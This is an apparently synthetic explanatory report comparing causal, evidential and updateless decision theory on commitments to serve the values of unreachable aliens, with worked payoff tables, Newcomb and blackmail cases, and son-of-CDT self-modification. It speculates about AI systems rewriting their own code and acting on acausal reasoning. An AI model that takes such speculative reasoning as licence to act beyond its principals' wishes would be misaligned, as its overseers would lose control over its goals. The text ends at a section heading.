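# Causal, evidential and updateless decision theory on commitments meant to influence distant aliens

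## Distant agents, commitments and three ways to decide

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Its main schools agree about most everyday choices but disagree about cases where a choice is evidence about something it does not cause. One such case involves civilisations too far apart ever to meet or exchange signals. A civilisation, or an AI system it builds, could commit to spending part of its resources on what distant aliens value, in the hope that aliens somewhere commit to doing the same in return. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) was the first long treatment of this idea, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

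Whether the hope could justify the sacrifice depends on which decision theory one uses. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it should choose the act with the best expected outcome, conditional on doing that act. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), it should follow the policy that looks best from a standpoint before its observations, and keep to that policy after making them. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make.

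### Agents beyond every horizon

Nothing travels faster than light, and space is expanding, so even the part of the universe we can see is mostly out of reach. Davis (2025), in *The Expanding Universe*, puts the particle horizon, the distance to the furthest objects whose light has had time to arrive, at about 46 billion light-years. The event horizon is nearer, and light that leaves a galaxy beyond it today will never reach us. We still see many such galaxies by light they gave off billions of years ago, but we will never see them as they are now. Our influence on distant galaxies is limited in a similar way, so Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, distinguishes the affectable universe from the observable one. About 95 per cent of the galaxies now visible lie outside the affectable universe. In this report, distant agents are agents so far away that we cannot physically affect them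 and they cannot physically affect us.

Nobody can observe what lies past the particle horizon, so we can only infer how much is there. The survey *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* allows for a "small universe", compact enough that we can already see everything in it. Otherwise, most matter, and perhaps an infinite number of galaxies, is out of sight. Galaxies show no sign of thinning out toward the edge of what we can see, and according to an essay in Nautilus, they look equally common and similarly built in every direction.

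The curvature of space also bears on the question, since a flat or open space of the simplest shape is infinite, while a closed one has a finite volume. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), which combines data from a large sky survey with measurements of the Big Bang's afterglow, gives a curvature parameter of 0.0021 ± 0.0011, where zero means flat and positive values mean open. This is consistent with a flat universe, though it leans towards an open one by about two standard deviations. It does not establish that the universe is infinite, because a flat space can wrap round on itself and a large enough closed space would look flat to us.

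Inflation, the burst of exponential expansion that most cosmologists think occurred in the first instants of the universe, gives a stronger argument. It can explain why the visible region is so uniform and flat only if space grew by a factor of at least about e⁶⁰. Totani (2020), in *Emergence of life in an inflationary universe*, argues that it would be a strange coincidence if inflation had stopped at that minimum. If it lasted twice as long, the uniform region around us holds about 10¹⁰⁰ stars, compared with 10²² in the observable part. This argument relies on a judgment about what would be natural, and no measurement determines the figure.

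A region of that size could hold a great many civilisations even if life almost never starts. Totani considers how the first self-copying strand of RNA could have formed by chance. Under Totani's baseline assumptions, a strand of 40 units, near the lower end of what might copy itself, would be expected to form about once per 10³⁹ stars. We would then very probably be alone in the observable universe, and the nearest independent life would typically be several hundred thousand times further away than its edge. But life would still start about 10⁶¹ times among the 10¹⁰⁰ stars. The inputs are uncertain by more than ten orders of magnitude, and nobody knows what fraction of living planets produces a civilisation, but with 10⁶¹ origins of life there could be many civilisations even if the true values are very unfavourable. Koonin (2007), in *The cosmological model of eternal inflation*, draws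 a much stronger conclusion from the theory of eternal inflation, in which new regions keep forming without end, namely that every large-scale history permitted by the laws of physics recurs infinitely often.

Someone who gives all this only even odds may still have reason to act as if it were true. Oesterheld argues that if our choices are correlated with those of other agents, they matter more the more such agents there are, so the large universe should get more weight in the decision than its probability alone would give it. The argument assumes that value adds up across places. A person who cares about the average welfare of everyone in existence might have far more influence in a small universe, and could use the same reasoning to give the small universe more weight.

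### Why their acts could matter to us

Unreachable aliens are relevant to an agent's decision only if the agent has universe-wide values, meaning that it cares about places it cannot reach. Someone who thinks torture is bad wherever it happens has such values, unlike someone who cares only about their own descendants.

Such values give two civilisations something to offer each other, because each controls a region that the other cares about but cannot affect. Oesterheld imagines an agent who wants only to reduce suffering, in a place where little suffering remains. Further effort to reduce it would add 1 unit of value by that agent's standards, while the same effort put into a flourishing society with art and science would add 100 units by the standards of agents elsewhere. Far away, a lover of art may live in a world that is already full of interesting things but also full of misery that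 would be easy to relieve. If each does what the other wants, both get more of what they value.

The gains do not always appear. Oesterheld also imagines the Namuhs, who care only about other Namuhs and whose bodies could not exist under our laws of physics, so nothing we do here could benefit them. Nor is there an overall gain if two rulers have equal stocks of steel and one wants only paperclips while the other wants only staples. When one uses steel to help the other, the first loses exactly as much as the second gains. It is also uncertain how many agents have universe-wide values. People in rich countries mostly prefer to give to local causes, even though the same money would do more in poor countries. Oesterheld infers that most people are altruistic to some extent but care more about what is near.

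### Commitments, and how they could bear on another agent

A commitment is a present act that fixes how an agent or its successors will act later, or makes a particular course of action much more likely. A successor is an agent that the original agent becomes or builds. Signing a contract with a penalty clause is a weak commitment. Handing a civilisation's affairs to an AI system whose goals include the good of distant aliens might be a strong one, and could last as long as the system does. Strong commitments matter more here because most of what a civilisation could do for distant agents lies in its future, when its successors will have more resources and a better idea of what aliens are likely to want. Without a commitment, those successors might abandon the effort.

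Commitments between people or between states usually work because the other side can see them. When a government publicly limits its own options, its rival finds out and changes its calculations. Distant agents cannot influence each other this way because no signal can pass between them.

An agent could respond to our commitment without receiving a signal from us. If it had a good enough model of us, for instance a copy of the program we run, it could work out whether we would commit and act on the answer. Acausal trade relies on this kind of prediction. It is an exchange between agents who cannot communicate, in which each acts on what it predicts the other will do. The parties need not resemble each other, but Oesterheld points out that they need models of each other, and that this can lead to a regress, because the aliens must predict what we predict about them in order to predict us.

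Two agents' choices can also be correlated when neither agent models the other. If they reason alike, whatever conclusion one reaches, the other has probably reached too. Correlation here means how much an agent's own choice changes the probability it assigns to another agent's choice, with no causal link between them. It is a feature of the agent's beliefs, and statistics could miss it entirely. Oesterheld notes that if two similar agents made the same decision every time, the record would show no correlation, because neither choice would vary. This kind of dependence between a distant agent's choice and ours, which EDT and UDT take into account and CDT does not, is commonly called acausal influence.

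### A prisoner's dilemma between near-copies

The usual model of correlated choice is a prisoner's dilemma played against one's own double. Two prisoners in separate cells must each confess or stay silent, and each cares only about their own sentence. In the version in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, both serve 5 years if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves 8 years. Confessing dominates, meaning that it shortens a prisoner's own sentence whatever the other does. But if both prisoners reason this way, each serves four years more than if both had stayed silent.

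In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) state the twin version of the prisoner's dilemma for two programs with identical source code. Each knows that the other runs the same code, but can learn what the code does only by deciding. If both run deterministically on the same inputs, they must choose alike, so the only possible outcomes are 1 year each if both stay silent and 5 years each if both confess. Many people then find silence obviously right. Defenders of confession reply that the twin's answer is causally independent of one's own, and that confessing is still the better response to either answer.

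The case does not depend on perfect copies. Oesterheld considers near-copies who differ in small ways, such as having forgotten a childhood memory or reading the instructions in Arial instead of Times New Roman. These differences barely affect their reasoning, so each player's choice remains strong evidence about the other's. The evidence weakens as the differences start to affect how the two think. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes an intermediate case in which a prisoner is 80 per cent confident that their partner will make the same choice.

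### Two civilisations

Suppose that we and one distant civilisation each decide, once, whether to commit to serving the other's values. Each commitment leaves the side that makes it 1 unit worse off and the other side 3 units better off. Our results are as follows.

| | They commit | They do not commit |
|---|---|---|
| **We commit** | 2 | −1 |
| **We do not commit** | 3 | 0 |

The other civilisation faces the same table with the roles exchanged. All four numbers measure value by our values, so the example requires no comparison between our units and theirs. It is a prisoner's dilemma, because refusing to commit is better by 1 in either column, but both sides do better if both commit than if neither does.

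We cannot observe the other civilisation, but we believe it reasons somewhat as we do. We think it commits with probability 0.6 if we commit and 0.1 if we do not. The difference of 0.5 is the correlation. Before we decide, the probability we assign to its committing depends on how likely we think we are to commit. If we think we are equally likely to commit or not, that probability is 0.35.

These probabilities are assumed, and a gap of 0.5 is generous. Twins choose alike because they share an origin, whereas civilisations with separate origins share at most the laws of physics, logic, and whatever pressures shape any species that learns to reason.

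### The formulas

Write U(a, s) for the value of the outcome when the agent does act a and the world is in state s. In the example, the states are "they commit" and "they do not". CDT and EDT both weight the value in each state by a probability and add up the results. They use different probabilities:

**CDT:** EU(a) = Σ P(s if a were done) × U(a, s)

**EDT:** EU(a) = Σ P(s given a) × U(a, s)

P(s given a) is ordinary conditional probability, the agent's confidence in s once it adds to its beliefs that it does a. P(s if a were done) is the probability that s would hold if the agent did a, with everything the act could not influence held fixed. When the act has no influence on the state, as with distant agents, this second probability equals P(s) for every act.

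The prisoner with the 80 per cent partner should stay silent according to EDT but confess according to CDT. If each year in prison counts as −1, the EDT value of confessing is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4, and the value of silence is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−8) = −2.4. For CDT, let p be the probability that the partner confesses. Confessing is then worth −5p, and silence is worth −8p − (1 − p), or −1 − 7p. Confessing is better by 1 + 2p, whatever p is. The 80 per cent figure doesn't affect the CDT comparison because it describes how the prisoner's choice is evidence about the partner's, and CDT uses the same p for both acts.

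UDT evaluates whole policies. Let f be a policy, h a complete history of the world, and P the probabilities the agent assigns before observing anything:

**UDT:** EU(f) = Σ P(h given f) × U(h)

The agent finds the policy with the highest value and then, on making observation x, does whatever that policy assigns to x. Wei Dai proposed the theory in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which treats the agent as a program that receives all its memories and sensory data as input. The program works out how the world would run if it, and every identical or logically equivalent computation in the world, returned one output instead of another. It never deletes the possibilities that its input rules out and rescales the rest, as ordinary Bayesian updating requires. Dai's original version chose an output for the input actually received, and a later revision chose the whole mapping from inputs to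 outputs, as in the formula above. The term P(h given f) poses a hard problem in both versions, because the agent needs probabilities for what follows from each possible output before it has finished computing its own. Dai assigned that job to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine".

### Two questions

CDT and EDT disagree about which kind of dependence counts, which MacDermott and colleagues express as the difference between intervening and conditioning. CDT intervenes on a decision, treating it as if it were set from outside. This cuts the decision's links to the disposition that produced it, so it provides no evidence about others with a similar disposition. EDT conditions on the decision, which keeps those links and the evidence they provide.

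UDT also changes the standpoint from which the agent evaluates its options. An updateful agent evaluates them after conditioning on everything it has observed, while an updateless agent evaluates them from the standpoint it had before observing anything. Oesterheld shows why this matters with a donation game among twenty people who think alike. Each can add $2 to everyone else's winnings or $5 to their own. One player arrives at the post office intending to cooperate, but the postal worker, who now predicts these games almost infallibly, reveals that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. The player's own choice is now almost no evidence about theirs, so an updateful evidential agent loses its reason to cooperate. But every player hears a similar forecast and reasons in the same way, which is why so many defect. If they had all decided beforehand to cooperate whatever the postal worker said,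 the forecast would have been different.

An agent can answer the two questions independently, so the possible answers form a grid. Each cell gives the agent's expected utility, and the last line gives its choice against a twin.

| | **Causal** | **Evidential** |
|---|---|---|
| **Updateful** | CDT: expectation if the agent intervenes on its act, given its observations. Confesses. | EDT: expectation given the act and the observations. Stays silent. |
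| **Updateless** | Updateless CDT: expectation if the agent intervenes on its policy. Confesses. | Updateless EDT: expectation given the policy. Stays silent. |

Against the twin, only the column matters, because neither prisoner observes anything before choosing and a policy is therefore just a single act. An updateless CDT agent still confesses, because changing its own policy does not physically change the twin's. MacDermott and colleagues add a column for functional decision theory (FDT), which is updateless and tells an agent to choose as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or modelled. An FDT agent stays silent. Dai's UDT belongs in the bottom row, but its column is open to interpretation. Dai meant it to be evidential, while MacDermott and colleagues prefer to group it with FDT. They also concede that nobody can yet say how an agent would find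 out what follows from changing an abstract procedure, and they think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute. The UDT formula above follows the evidential reading, because it conditions on the policy.

The two civilisations are in the twins' position as long as neither learns anything about the other. Suppose our theorists could reliably calculate, before we choose, whether the other civilisation commits. If they find that it does, an updateful agent puts the probability of its committing close to 1 whichever act it considers, so the figures of 0.6 and 0.1 no longer apply. An updateless agent would compare four policies: always commit, never commit, commit only if the other side does, or commit only if it does not. It would evaluate them using the probabilities it had before the calculation, when its own policy was still evidence about what the other civilisation would do.

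## Causal decision theory: commitments count only for what they cause

People who hold CDT think of an act as a way of making things happen, so they count only its effects as reasons for it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that this is the theory's greatest appeal, because choosing an act for any other reason seems bizarre. If we spend resources on what distant aliens value, we bring about some good by their standards and a loss by ours, but we don't affect what the aliens do. If we committed anyway because it would be good news to learn that we had, we would be doing what the philosopher David Lewis, a defender of CDT, called "managing the news".

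### The calculation for the two civilisations

Let q be the probability we give to the other civilisation's committing. Neither of our acts can affect what it does, so CDT uses the same q for both:

**We commit:** 2q + (−1)(1 − q) = 3q − 1

**We do not commit:** 3q + 0(1 − q) = 3q

Committing is worse by exactly 1, whatever q is.

| q | We commit | We do not commit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
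| 0.35 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The same conclusion follows without any probabilities. Refusing is better by 1 whether or not the aliens commit, so our ignorance of what they will do gives us no reason to do anything else. This kind of dominance argument can fail when the choice affects the outcome being held fixed. For example, a student could argue that revising for an exam is pointless because an evening off is pleasant whether they pass or fail, but revising affects whether they pass. Distant aliens are too far away for our choice to affect theirs, so a causal decision theorist can accept the argument in this case.

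The figures of 0.6 and 0.1 still affect how much value we expect. As we become confident that we will refuse, our estimate of q falls towards 0.1 and our expected value falls towards 0.3, so our refusal is bad news about the aliens. A causal decision theorist can admit and regret this without seeing a reason to commit. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, points out that it is ambiguous whether a CDT agent should revise its probabilities in light of its own plans and then recalculate. In some problems, revising them makes its decision unstable. Here it makes no difference, because no value of q changes the ranking.

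Carlsmith rejects CDT but explains it sympathetically through Newcomb's problem, the standard test case. A player can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the player would take both. If the player is 1 per cent confident that the opaque box is full, CDT values taking it alone at $10,000 and taking both at $11,000. The gap is $1,000 at any level of confidence. Carlsmith imagines a friend who can see inside the opaque box and wants the player to leave as rich as possible. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty. Likewise, an observer who could see both civilisations and cared only about our values would advise us not to commit, whatever the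 aliens were doing.

Players who take one box usually leave richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor gave those players better options, and that the players then left $1,000 behind. They could likewise say that a civilisation that commits and turns out to have generous counterparts elsewhere was lucky in its circumstances but chose the worse of its two possible acts. Many philosophers accept this reasoning. In a 2009 survey that Carlsmith cites, 31 per cent favoured taking both boxes, 21 per cent favoured taking one, and 47 per cent gave some other answer.

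Considering a long plan instead of a single act also does not help. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) proves that a policy has the same causal value whether the agent intervenes on all its future acts together or on the next act alone, because intervening on a future act provides no extra evidence. Under CDT, even a commitment that binds our successors for a million years does not influence the aliens, because they will never notice any of the acts it produces.

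### Commitments that someone reads

A CDT agent will still give something up to make a commitment if somebody finds out about it and responds, as two well-known cases show.

The first is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. Elias Schmied retells it in *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A traveller is dying of thirst in the desert with no money. A driver who is very good at predicting people will take the traveller to the city only if the driver expects to receive $1,000 on arrival. The driver has no way to enforce payment. Once in the city, a CDT agent would not pay, because paying would no longer cause anything good. The driver foresees this and leaves the agent in the desert.

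Suppose the agent can bind itself to pay before the driver makes the prediction, survival is worth $1 million to the agent, and the driver is right 99 per cent of the time. If the agent binds itself, the expected value is 0.99 × $999,000, or $989,010. If it does not, it survives only if the driver makes a mistake, so the expected value is 0.01 × $1 million, or $10,000. CDT therefore recommends binding. The commitment changes the agent, and the driver detects the change and acts on it, so every step is an ordinary cause. A resolution that the agent would reconsider at the cash machine is no use, since the driver would foresee that too.

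In Schmied's blackmail case, someone who knows an embarrassing secret demands $100 to keep quiet. The blackmailer loses a little by making the threat, so makes it only after predicting that the victim will pay. Suppose exposure would be as bad for the victim as losing $500. Once threatened, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 is better than losing $500. But before the blackmailer has made any prediction, the same agent would bind itself to refuse. If the blackmailer's predictions are right 99 per cent of the time, an agent who will pay expects to lose $99, while an agent bound to refuse expects to lose $5, because there is a 1 per cent chance that the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment and makes the threat.

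A CDT civilisation could have similar reasons to make commitments that its neighbours can read. For civilisations that no signal can reach, the calculation still gives a loss of 1.

### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

Making a separate commitment for every possible driver and blackmailer would be laborious, so an agent that can rewrite its own code could make one general change instead. The result is usually called son-of-CDT, the successor that a CDT agent would choose.

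Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, illustrate this with an agent about to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. If the agent can rewrite itself before the copying, CDT recommends that it become a cooperator, because the rewriting causes the copy to be a cooperator too. If the agent misses that chance and gets another after the copying, CDT recommends no change, even though the agent's preferences are the same, because nothing it does to itself can now alter the copy.

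Soares and Fallenstein derive from this the general rule that, at any time t, a CDT agent would rewrite itself to act from then on in whatever way looks best according to the causal effects available at t. The rewritten agent does well in problems that start after the rewriting and as badly as before in problems that had already started. *Son of CDT*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes the successor as acting as though it controlled only things that are both logically correlated with its choices and causally downstream of its creation. In Newcomb's problem, the successor takes one box if the predictor examines the successor itself, but takes both if the predictor examined only the parent and worked out what it would build. Any agents the successor builds inherit the same cutoff.

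Whether the successor cooperates with another agent depends on whether the rewriting can affect that agent, though the division is often described as depending on whether the agent chooses after the rewriting. The successor will therefore not cooperate with aliens beyond our reach, even if they first learn to reason a billion years from now. CDT judges the choice of a successor by its effects, like any other act, and the aliens commit with the same probability q whichever successor we build. A successor that serves their values is worth 3q − 1 to us, and one that does not is worth 3q. Oesterheld, who favours cooperation with distant agents, accepts that CDT's self-modification does not lead to it.

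An agent's commitment also cannot affect predictions based on a study of the agent before it rewrote itself, even when the predictor is nearby. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the prediction precedes the agent's birth. A CDT agent with a perfect ability to bind itself would still take both boxes, since it could never influence the prediction. Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail" is an example with more money at stake. A researcher holds a copy of an AI system's original code and can release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the system will pay. The system can rewrite itself after the researcher has taken the code but before the researcher decides.

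The CDT system assumes that binding itself to refuse cannot change how the researcher's model behaves, even though a researcher who studied the original code could work out that the system would bind itself. If it is sure that the model does not rewrite itself, it expects the blackmail to come anyway, so it prefers paying $100 million to losing $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that such a system would pay $49 million to avoid receiving the commitment.

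### Would the successor really keep the exception?

One objection to this account, from an online discussion of son-of-CDT, concerns an agent that wants only to produce paperclips. The agent can keep control or hand over to one of two successors. The first takes account of logical correlations formed after the handover but treats earlier ones as CDT does. The second takes account of all of them, as FDT does. The objector thinks the agent would choose the second, because that successor would win more resources in problems that had already begun and turn them into more paperclips.

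The objection fails if we calculate as CDT requires. Suppose a predictor examined the paperclip-maker before the handover, and let p be the probability that the opaque box is full. The successor with the exception takes both boxes and gets an expected 1,000,000p + 1,000, while the one without it takes a single box and gets an expected 1,000,000p. The paperclip-maker cannot change p, so it prefers the exception. In the same discussion, the objector conceded that they had assumed launching a successor would make the predictor look again. If the predictor did look again, the handover would causally affect the new prediction, and both successors would take one box.

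The objector could fairly reply that writing an exception may take effort, and that a CDT agent that expected to meet few early predictors might not bother. But a successor without the exception might give up a large share of a civilisation's resources for the aliens' sake, so a CDT agent would find this exception worth writing. Nobody has a full specification of son-of-CDT either, because what a CDT agent would build depends on what it expects its successor to face. If it expected large rewards for choosing options in alphabetical order, it would build an agent that did so. But we don't need the full specification to see that no choice of successor affects agents out of reach.

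A related disagreement arose in 2026 over Schmied's post, which invites readers to commit, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Schmied holds that anyone who does this becomes an FDT agent in practice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the originators of FDT, objected that a CDT agent who makes such a commitment becomes son-of-CDT, which differs from FDT and loses every race to commit first. Schmied replied that humans, and probably almost all agents when they consider the commitment, do not have this problem. Schmied argued that the difference would matter only if somebody had already been predicting them closely enough to distinguish making the commitment from adopting FDT, and nobody has.

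The reply is plausible for predictors, since it would be remarkable for a blackmailer to have a detailed model of a human being from last year. But cooperation with distant aliens can rest on similarity alone, without any predictor. The answer then depends on whether the commitment "it would have been good to have made" includes benefits that we do not cause, and a causal decision theorist will leave the aliens out. Schmied concedes in a note that the commitment still requires the correct account of what would follow from each choice, but treats this as a separate issue. For distant aliens, that issue decides the answer, so Yudkowsky is right that the two kinds of agent differ.

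### Where a CDT agent would gain after all

We may eventually be able to influence some aliens causally. Suppose there is a probability r that the other civilisation will observe our commitment before making its own choice, and that seeing it would raise the probability of its committing by 0.5. Its commitment is worth 3 to us, so ours has an expected causal benefit of 1.5r. Making ours loses us 1, so CDT recommends committing if r is above two thirds. As in ordinary diplomacy, the commitment works by being seen, so this gives us no reason to serve aliens who will never see it. The probability r may also be tiny. If the nearest independent life is far beyond the edge of the observable universe, as Totani's baseline figures imply, no aliens are close enough for us to influence.

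#### Being someone else's simulation

We might instead be a simulation the aliens are running to find out what we would do. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts by applying this idea to Newcomb's problem. A player who is 50 per cent confident of being the predictor's simulation has a causal reason to take one box, because a simulated player's choice determines whether the predictor puts the $1,000,000 in the real player's box. The expected advantage is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500. This reasoning requires the simulated player to care about money that goes to the real player. In our case, universe-wide values would meet that condition, since they include what happens outside the simulation.

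We can fit the two civilisations to the same model. Suppose the aliens toss a fair coin. On tails, they simulate us and do whatever the simulation does. On heads, they ignore us and commit with probability 0.2. Overall, they commit with probability 0.6 if we commit and 0.1 if we do not, as in the original example. If we are the simulation, committing makes the aliens commit, which is worth 3. If we are the real civilisation, committing lowers our payoff by 1.

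The answer now depends on how likely we are to be the simulation, which is disputed even when all the facts about the coin are known. One view is that facing the choice is no evidence about how the coin landed. Tails then keeps its probability of one half, and since tails would mean that there are two of us, we are the simulation with probability one quarter. CDT is indifferent, because the expected gain from committing, 3 × ¼, equals the expected loss, 1 × ¾. The other view gives equal weight to the three positions we might occupy: the real civilisation after heads, the real civilisation after tails, and the simulation. Committing is then better by 3 × ⅓ − 1 × ⅔, or one third.

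Cooper and colleagues extend the approach to cases without simulations. In one of their examples, a prisoner has a twin who reasons much as she does and who has to make the same choice on two occasions. The prisoner can model the twin as running three simulations of her each time and usually doing what most of them do. She then has six simulated counterparts, so she gives a probability of only one seventh to being the real prisoner. With suitable beliefs of this kind, CDT always allows the policy that looked best beforehand, as long as the other agent's behaviour varies smoothly with one's own policy. In some cases where the behaviour jumps, no reasonable beliefs about who one is make CDT allow that policy.

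For aliens who merely think like us, I am inclined to be suspicious of this repair.

The mathematics is sound, but no distant alien is running a model of us, and a causal decision theorist who did not already want the evidential answer would have little reason to believe they were part of one. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is certain to behave exactly as it does, but distant aliens are far less similar to us than that.

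#### Branches and descendants

Oesterheld finds a weaker form of the argument for causal decision theorists who accept the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the universe constantly splits into branches containing near-copies of each agent. An agent can causally affect all of its future branches, so it has a causal reason to commit its future selves to cooperating with each other. If the payoffs between two future branches were those of our example, one commitment before the split would give each branch 2 instead of 0. Without it, an agent following CDT would refuse in each branch after the split. The argument covers only agents who branch off after the commitment, so it excludes branches that have already separated from ours and aliens beyond the horizon.

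Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, raises a similar possibility without the quantum mechanics. The example is a brand that compels its bearers to cooperate with one another. A CDT agent facing a stranger it can't affect would refuse the brand, and others would be foolish to cooperate with that agent, since it would not return the favour. But a common ancestor of the agent and the stranger would want both to accept every such brand available, because the ancestor's choice would affect both sides.

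We and the distant aliens have no such ancestor, as far as anyone knows. Our regions may have been in contact in the very early universe, but nobody was around to make a commitment. But if we send settlers to many galaxies, the expansion of space will eventually carry some of them out of each other's reach, and their values may drift apart. A CDT civilisation would have good reason to bind them all to mutual cooperation before they leave. Settlers who left without a commitment and still followed CDT would have no reason to make one after losing contact.

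#### Counting logical dependence as causal

The remaining exception changes what counts as a cause. Cooper and colleagues cite work by Wolfgang Spohn, Roland Poellinger and Yudkowsky in which an agent's decision influences a prediction of it in some more than evidential sense. In one rough version, the agent chooses the abstract fact of what its reasoning leads to, and that fact affects both its own act and the contents of the box. The agent therefore influences both its physical act and the prediction, whereas in the simulation argument it can influence only one of them.

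An agent of this kind could have a reason to commit if the aliens' reasoning was similar enough to its own. Whether to call the theory causal is partly a question of terminology, but it is not CDT as defined here, because it does not hold the aliens' choice fixed. It can also disagree with EDT. Suppose our choice and theirs are correlated only because similar evolutionary pressures made both species generous. EDT could still count that correlation as a reason to commit, depending on what else we know about ourselves. A theory that counts only shared reasoning would not, so under it we should keep our resources.

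## Evidential decision theory: a commitment as evidence of what similar agents do

If we learn that we have committed to serving distant aliens' values, we should become more confident that civilisations that reason like us have committed as well. An evidential agent counts this as a reason to commit, and it need not believe that its commitment causes anything beyond its horizon.

### The verdict and the threshold

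For the two civilisations, EDT uses a probability of 0.6 to evaluate committing and 0.1 to evaluate refusing:

**We commit:** 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8

**We do not commit:** 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.3

Committing is better by 0.5. CDT made it worse by 1, starting from the same table and the same beliefs.

To find the general condition, let g be what the other side's commitment is worth to us and c what ours costs us. Let p₁ be the probability that they commit if we do, and p₀ the probability that they commit if we do not. Committing is then worth g × p₁ − c, and refusing is worth g × p₀. EDT recommends committing when

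**g × (p₁ − p₀) > c**

In the example, 3 × 0.5 is 1.5, which is more than the 1 the agent gives up by committing. With these payoffs, evidential decision theory favors committing only if the difference between the two probabilities is more than one third.

The condition does not depend on how generous the aliens are in general. Suppose they would commit with probability 0.9 if we did and 0.8 if we did not. Committing is then worth 1.7 and refusing is worth 2.4, so an evidential agent refuses, even though it is confident that the aliens will help it. If the probabilities are 0.4 and 0, it commits, even though the aliens will probably refuse.

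### Why many weak correlations might be enough

A difference of one third is a lot to expect from a single alien species. Oesterheld's argument for ECL relies instead on a universe large enough to contain a great many species. It also assumes that some agents think about problems like this one much as we do but have different universe-wide values, and that these agents can sometimes help each other a lot while giving up little.

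Agents like these are in roughly the position of the twenty players in the donation game, who each choose between giving $2 to every other player and getting $5 themselves. With only one other player, cooperating could never pay, because even a certain $2 is less than $5. With 19 others, an evidential player should cooperate if doing so raises each one's probability of cooperating by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. The game is adapted from one by Douglas Hofstadter, whose idea of superrationality is that rational players will all find the same answer and should therefore cooperate. Oesterheld prefers to argue from similarity in ways of thinking, which comes in degrees and doesn't require showing that the aliens are rational.

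Oesterheld expects most of the correlations to be weak or absent. Suppose that 99.99 per cent of agents have never thought about the question and so are not correlated with us, and that the remaining billion are. If our cooperating raises the probability that each of them cooperates by 1 percentage point, we should expect 10 million more cooperators.

Multiplying small probabilities by huge numbers may recall Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger extracts money by promising an enormous reward that almost certainly does not exist. Oesterheld replies that many nearly independent small chances behave differently from a single one. If each ball in a box of a million has a one in a thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a 2024 FAQ by Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred, accepts that the comparison would be fair if we had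 a small chance of influencing everyone and a large chance of influencing no one. Nguyen and Aldred think only someone very confident in CDT is likely to hold this view. That seems too narrow, since a person could accept EDT and still doubt that alien minds resemble ours in the relevant way. This doubt applies to all the aliens at once, so the actual gain might be zero everywhere even though the expected gain is unchanged.

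Some correlations could also be negative, so that our cooperating made certain agents less likely to cooperate. Oesterheld doubts that evolution produces many minds that reason as we do and then invert the answer. There is also a mathematical limit on how negative the correlations can be overall. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree. If each agent's choice is written as 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, the covariance between two choices, which measures how they vary together, lies between −¼ and ¼. Among n agents, the average covariance between pairs cannot be lower than −1/(4(n − 1)). An average agent's covariances with all the others therefore add up to at least −¼, however many agents there are, but with a billion agents they could add up to as much as about 250 million. This limit applies only to the average agent, so the total for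 us could still be lower than −¼.

### What the numbers do and do not settle

Ten million extra cooperators benefit us only if enough of their help reaches what we value. Oesterheld illustrates this with n agents whose choices are perfectly correlated. Each agent produces either b units for its own values or b′ units for each of k others, chosen at random from the n. Each cooperator helps us with probability k/n, so if all n cooperate we can expect k × b′ units. The number of agents cancels out, and cooperating is better when k × b′ exceeds b. But if our choice made each agent only 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, the expected help we gain by cooperating would be a hundredth of that, however large n is.

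Weak correlations can be enough if many agents share our values, because our choice is then also evidence about theirs. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Nguyen and Aldred, 2024) gives a model with a million agents, of whom 10,000 share our values and the rest have values that are neutral from our point of view. Each agent can put $1 towards its own values, or produce $3 and split it evenly among the values of all million agents. Our choice raises the probability that another agent makes the same choice by 0.002 if it shares our values and by 0.001 if it does not. The expected amounts going to our values are as follows.

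| | We keep $1 | We share $3 |
|---|---|---|
| From our own act | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| From agents who share our values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| From agents with other values | $0 | $29.70 |
| **Total** | **about $21** | **about $30** |

Sharing is better, and the dollar we give up ourselves hardly affects the result. Most of the cost comes from agents with our values, who become more likely to give up their dollars too. If both correlations were half as strong, both totals would fall by about half and sharing would still be better. In a much larger population, sharing could still be better with far weaker correlations.

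Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on the ratio between the two correlations. With these payoffs, it stops being worthwhile if our correlation with agents who have other values is less than about a third of our correlation with agents who share ours. A large universe multiplies the costs and benefits of cooperation by the same factor, so it can make up for weak correlations but not for very unequal ones. How unequal they are is disputed.

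### Helping agents we know nothing about

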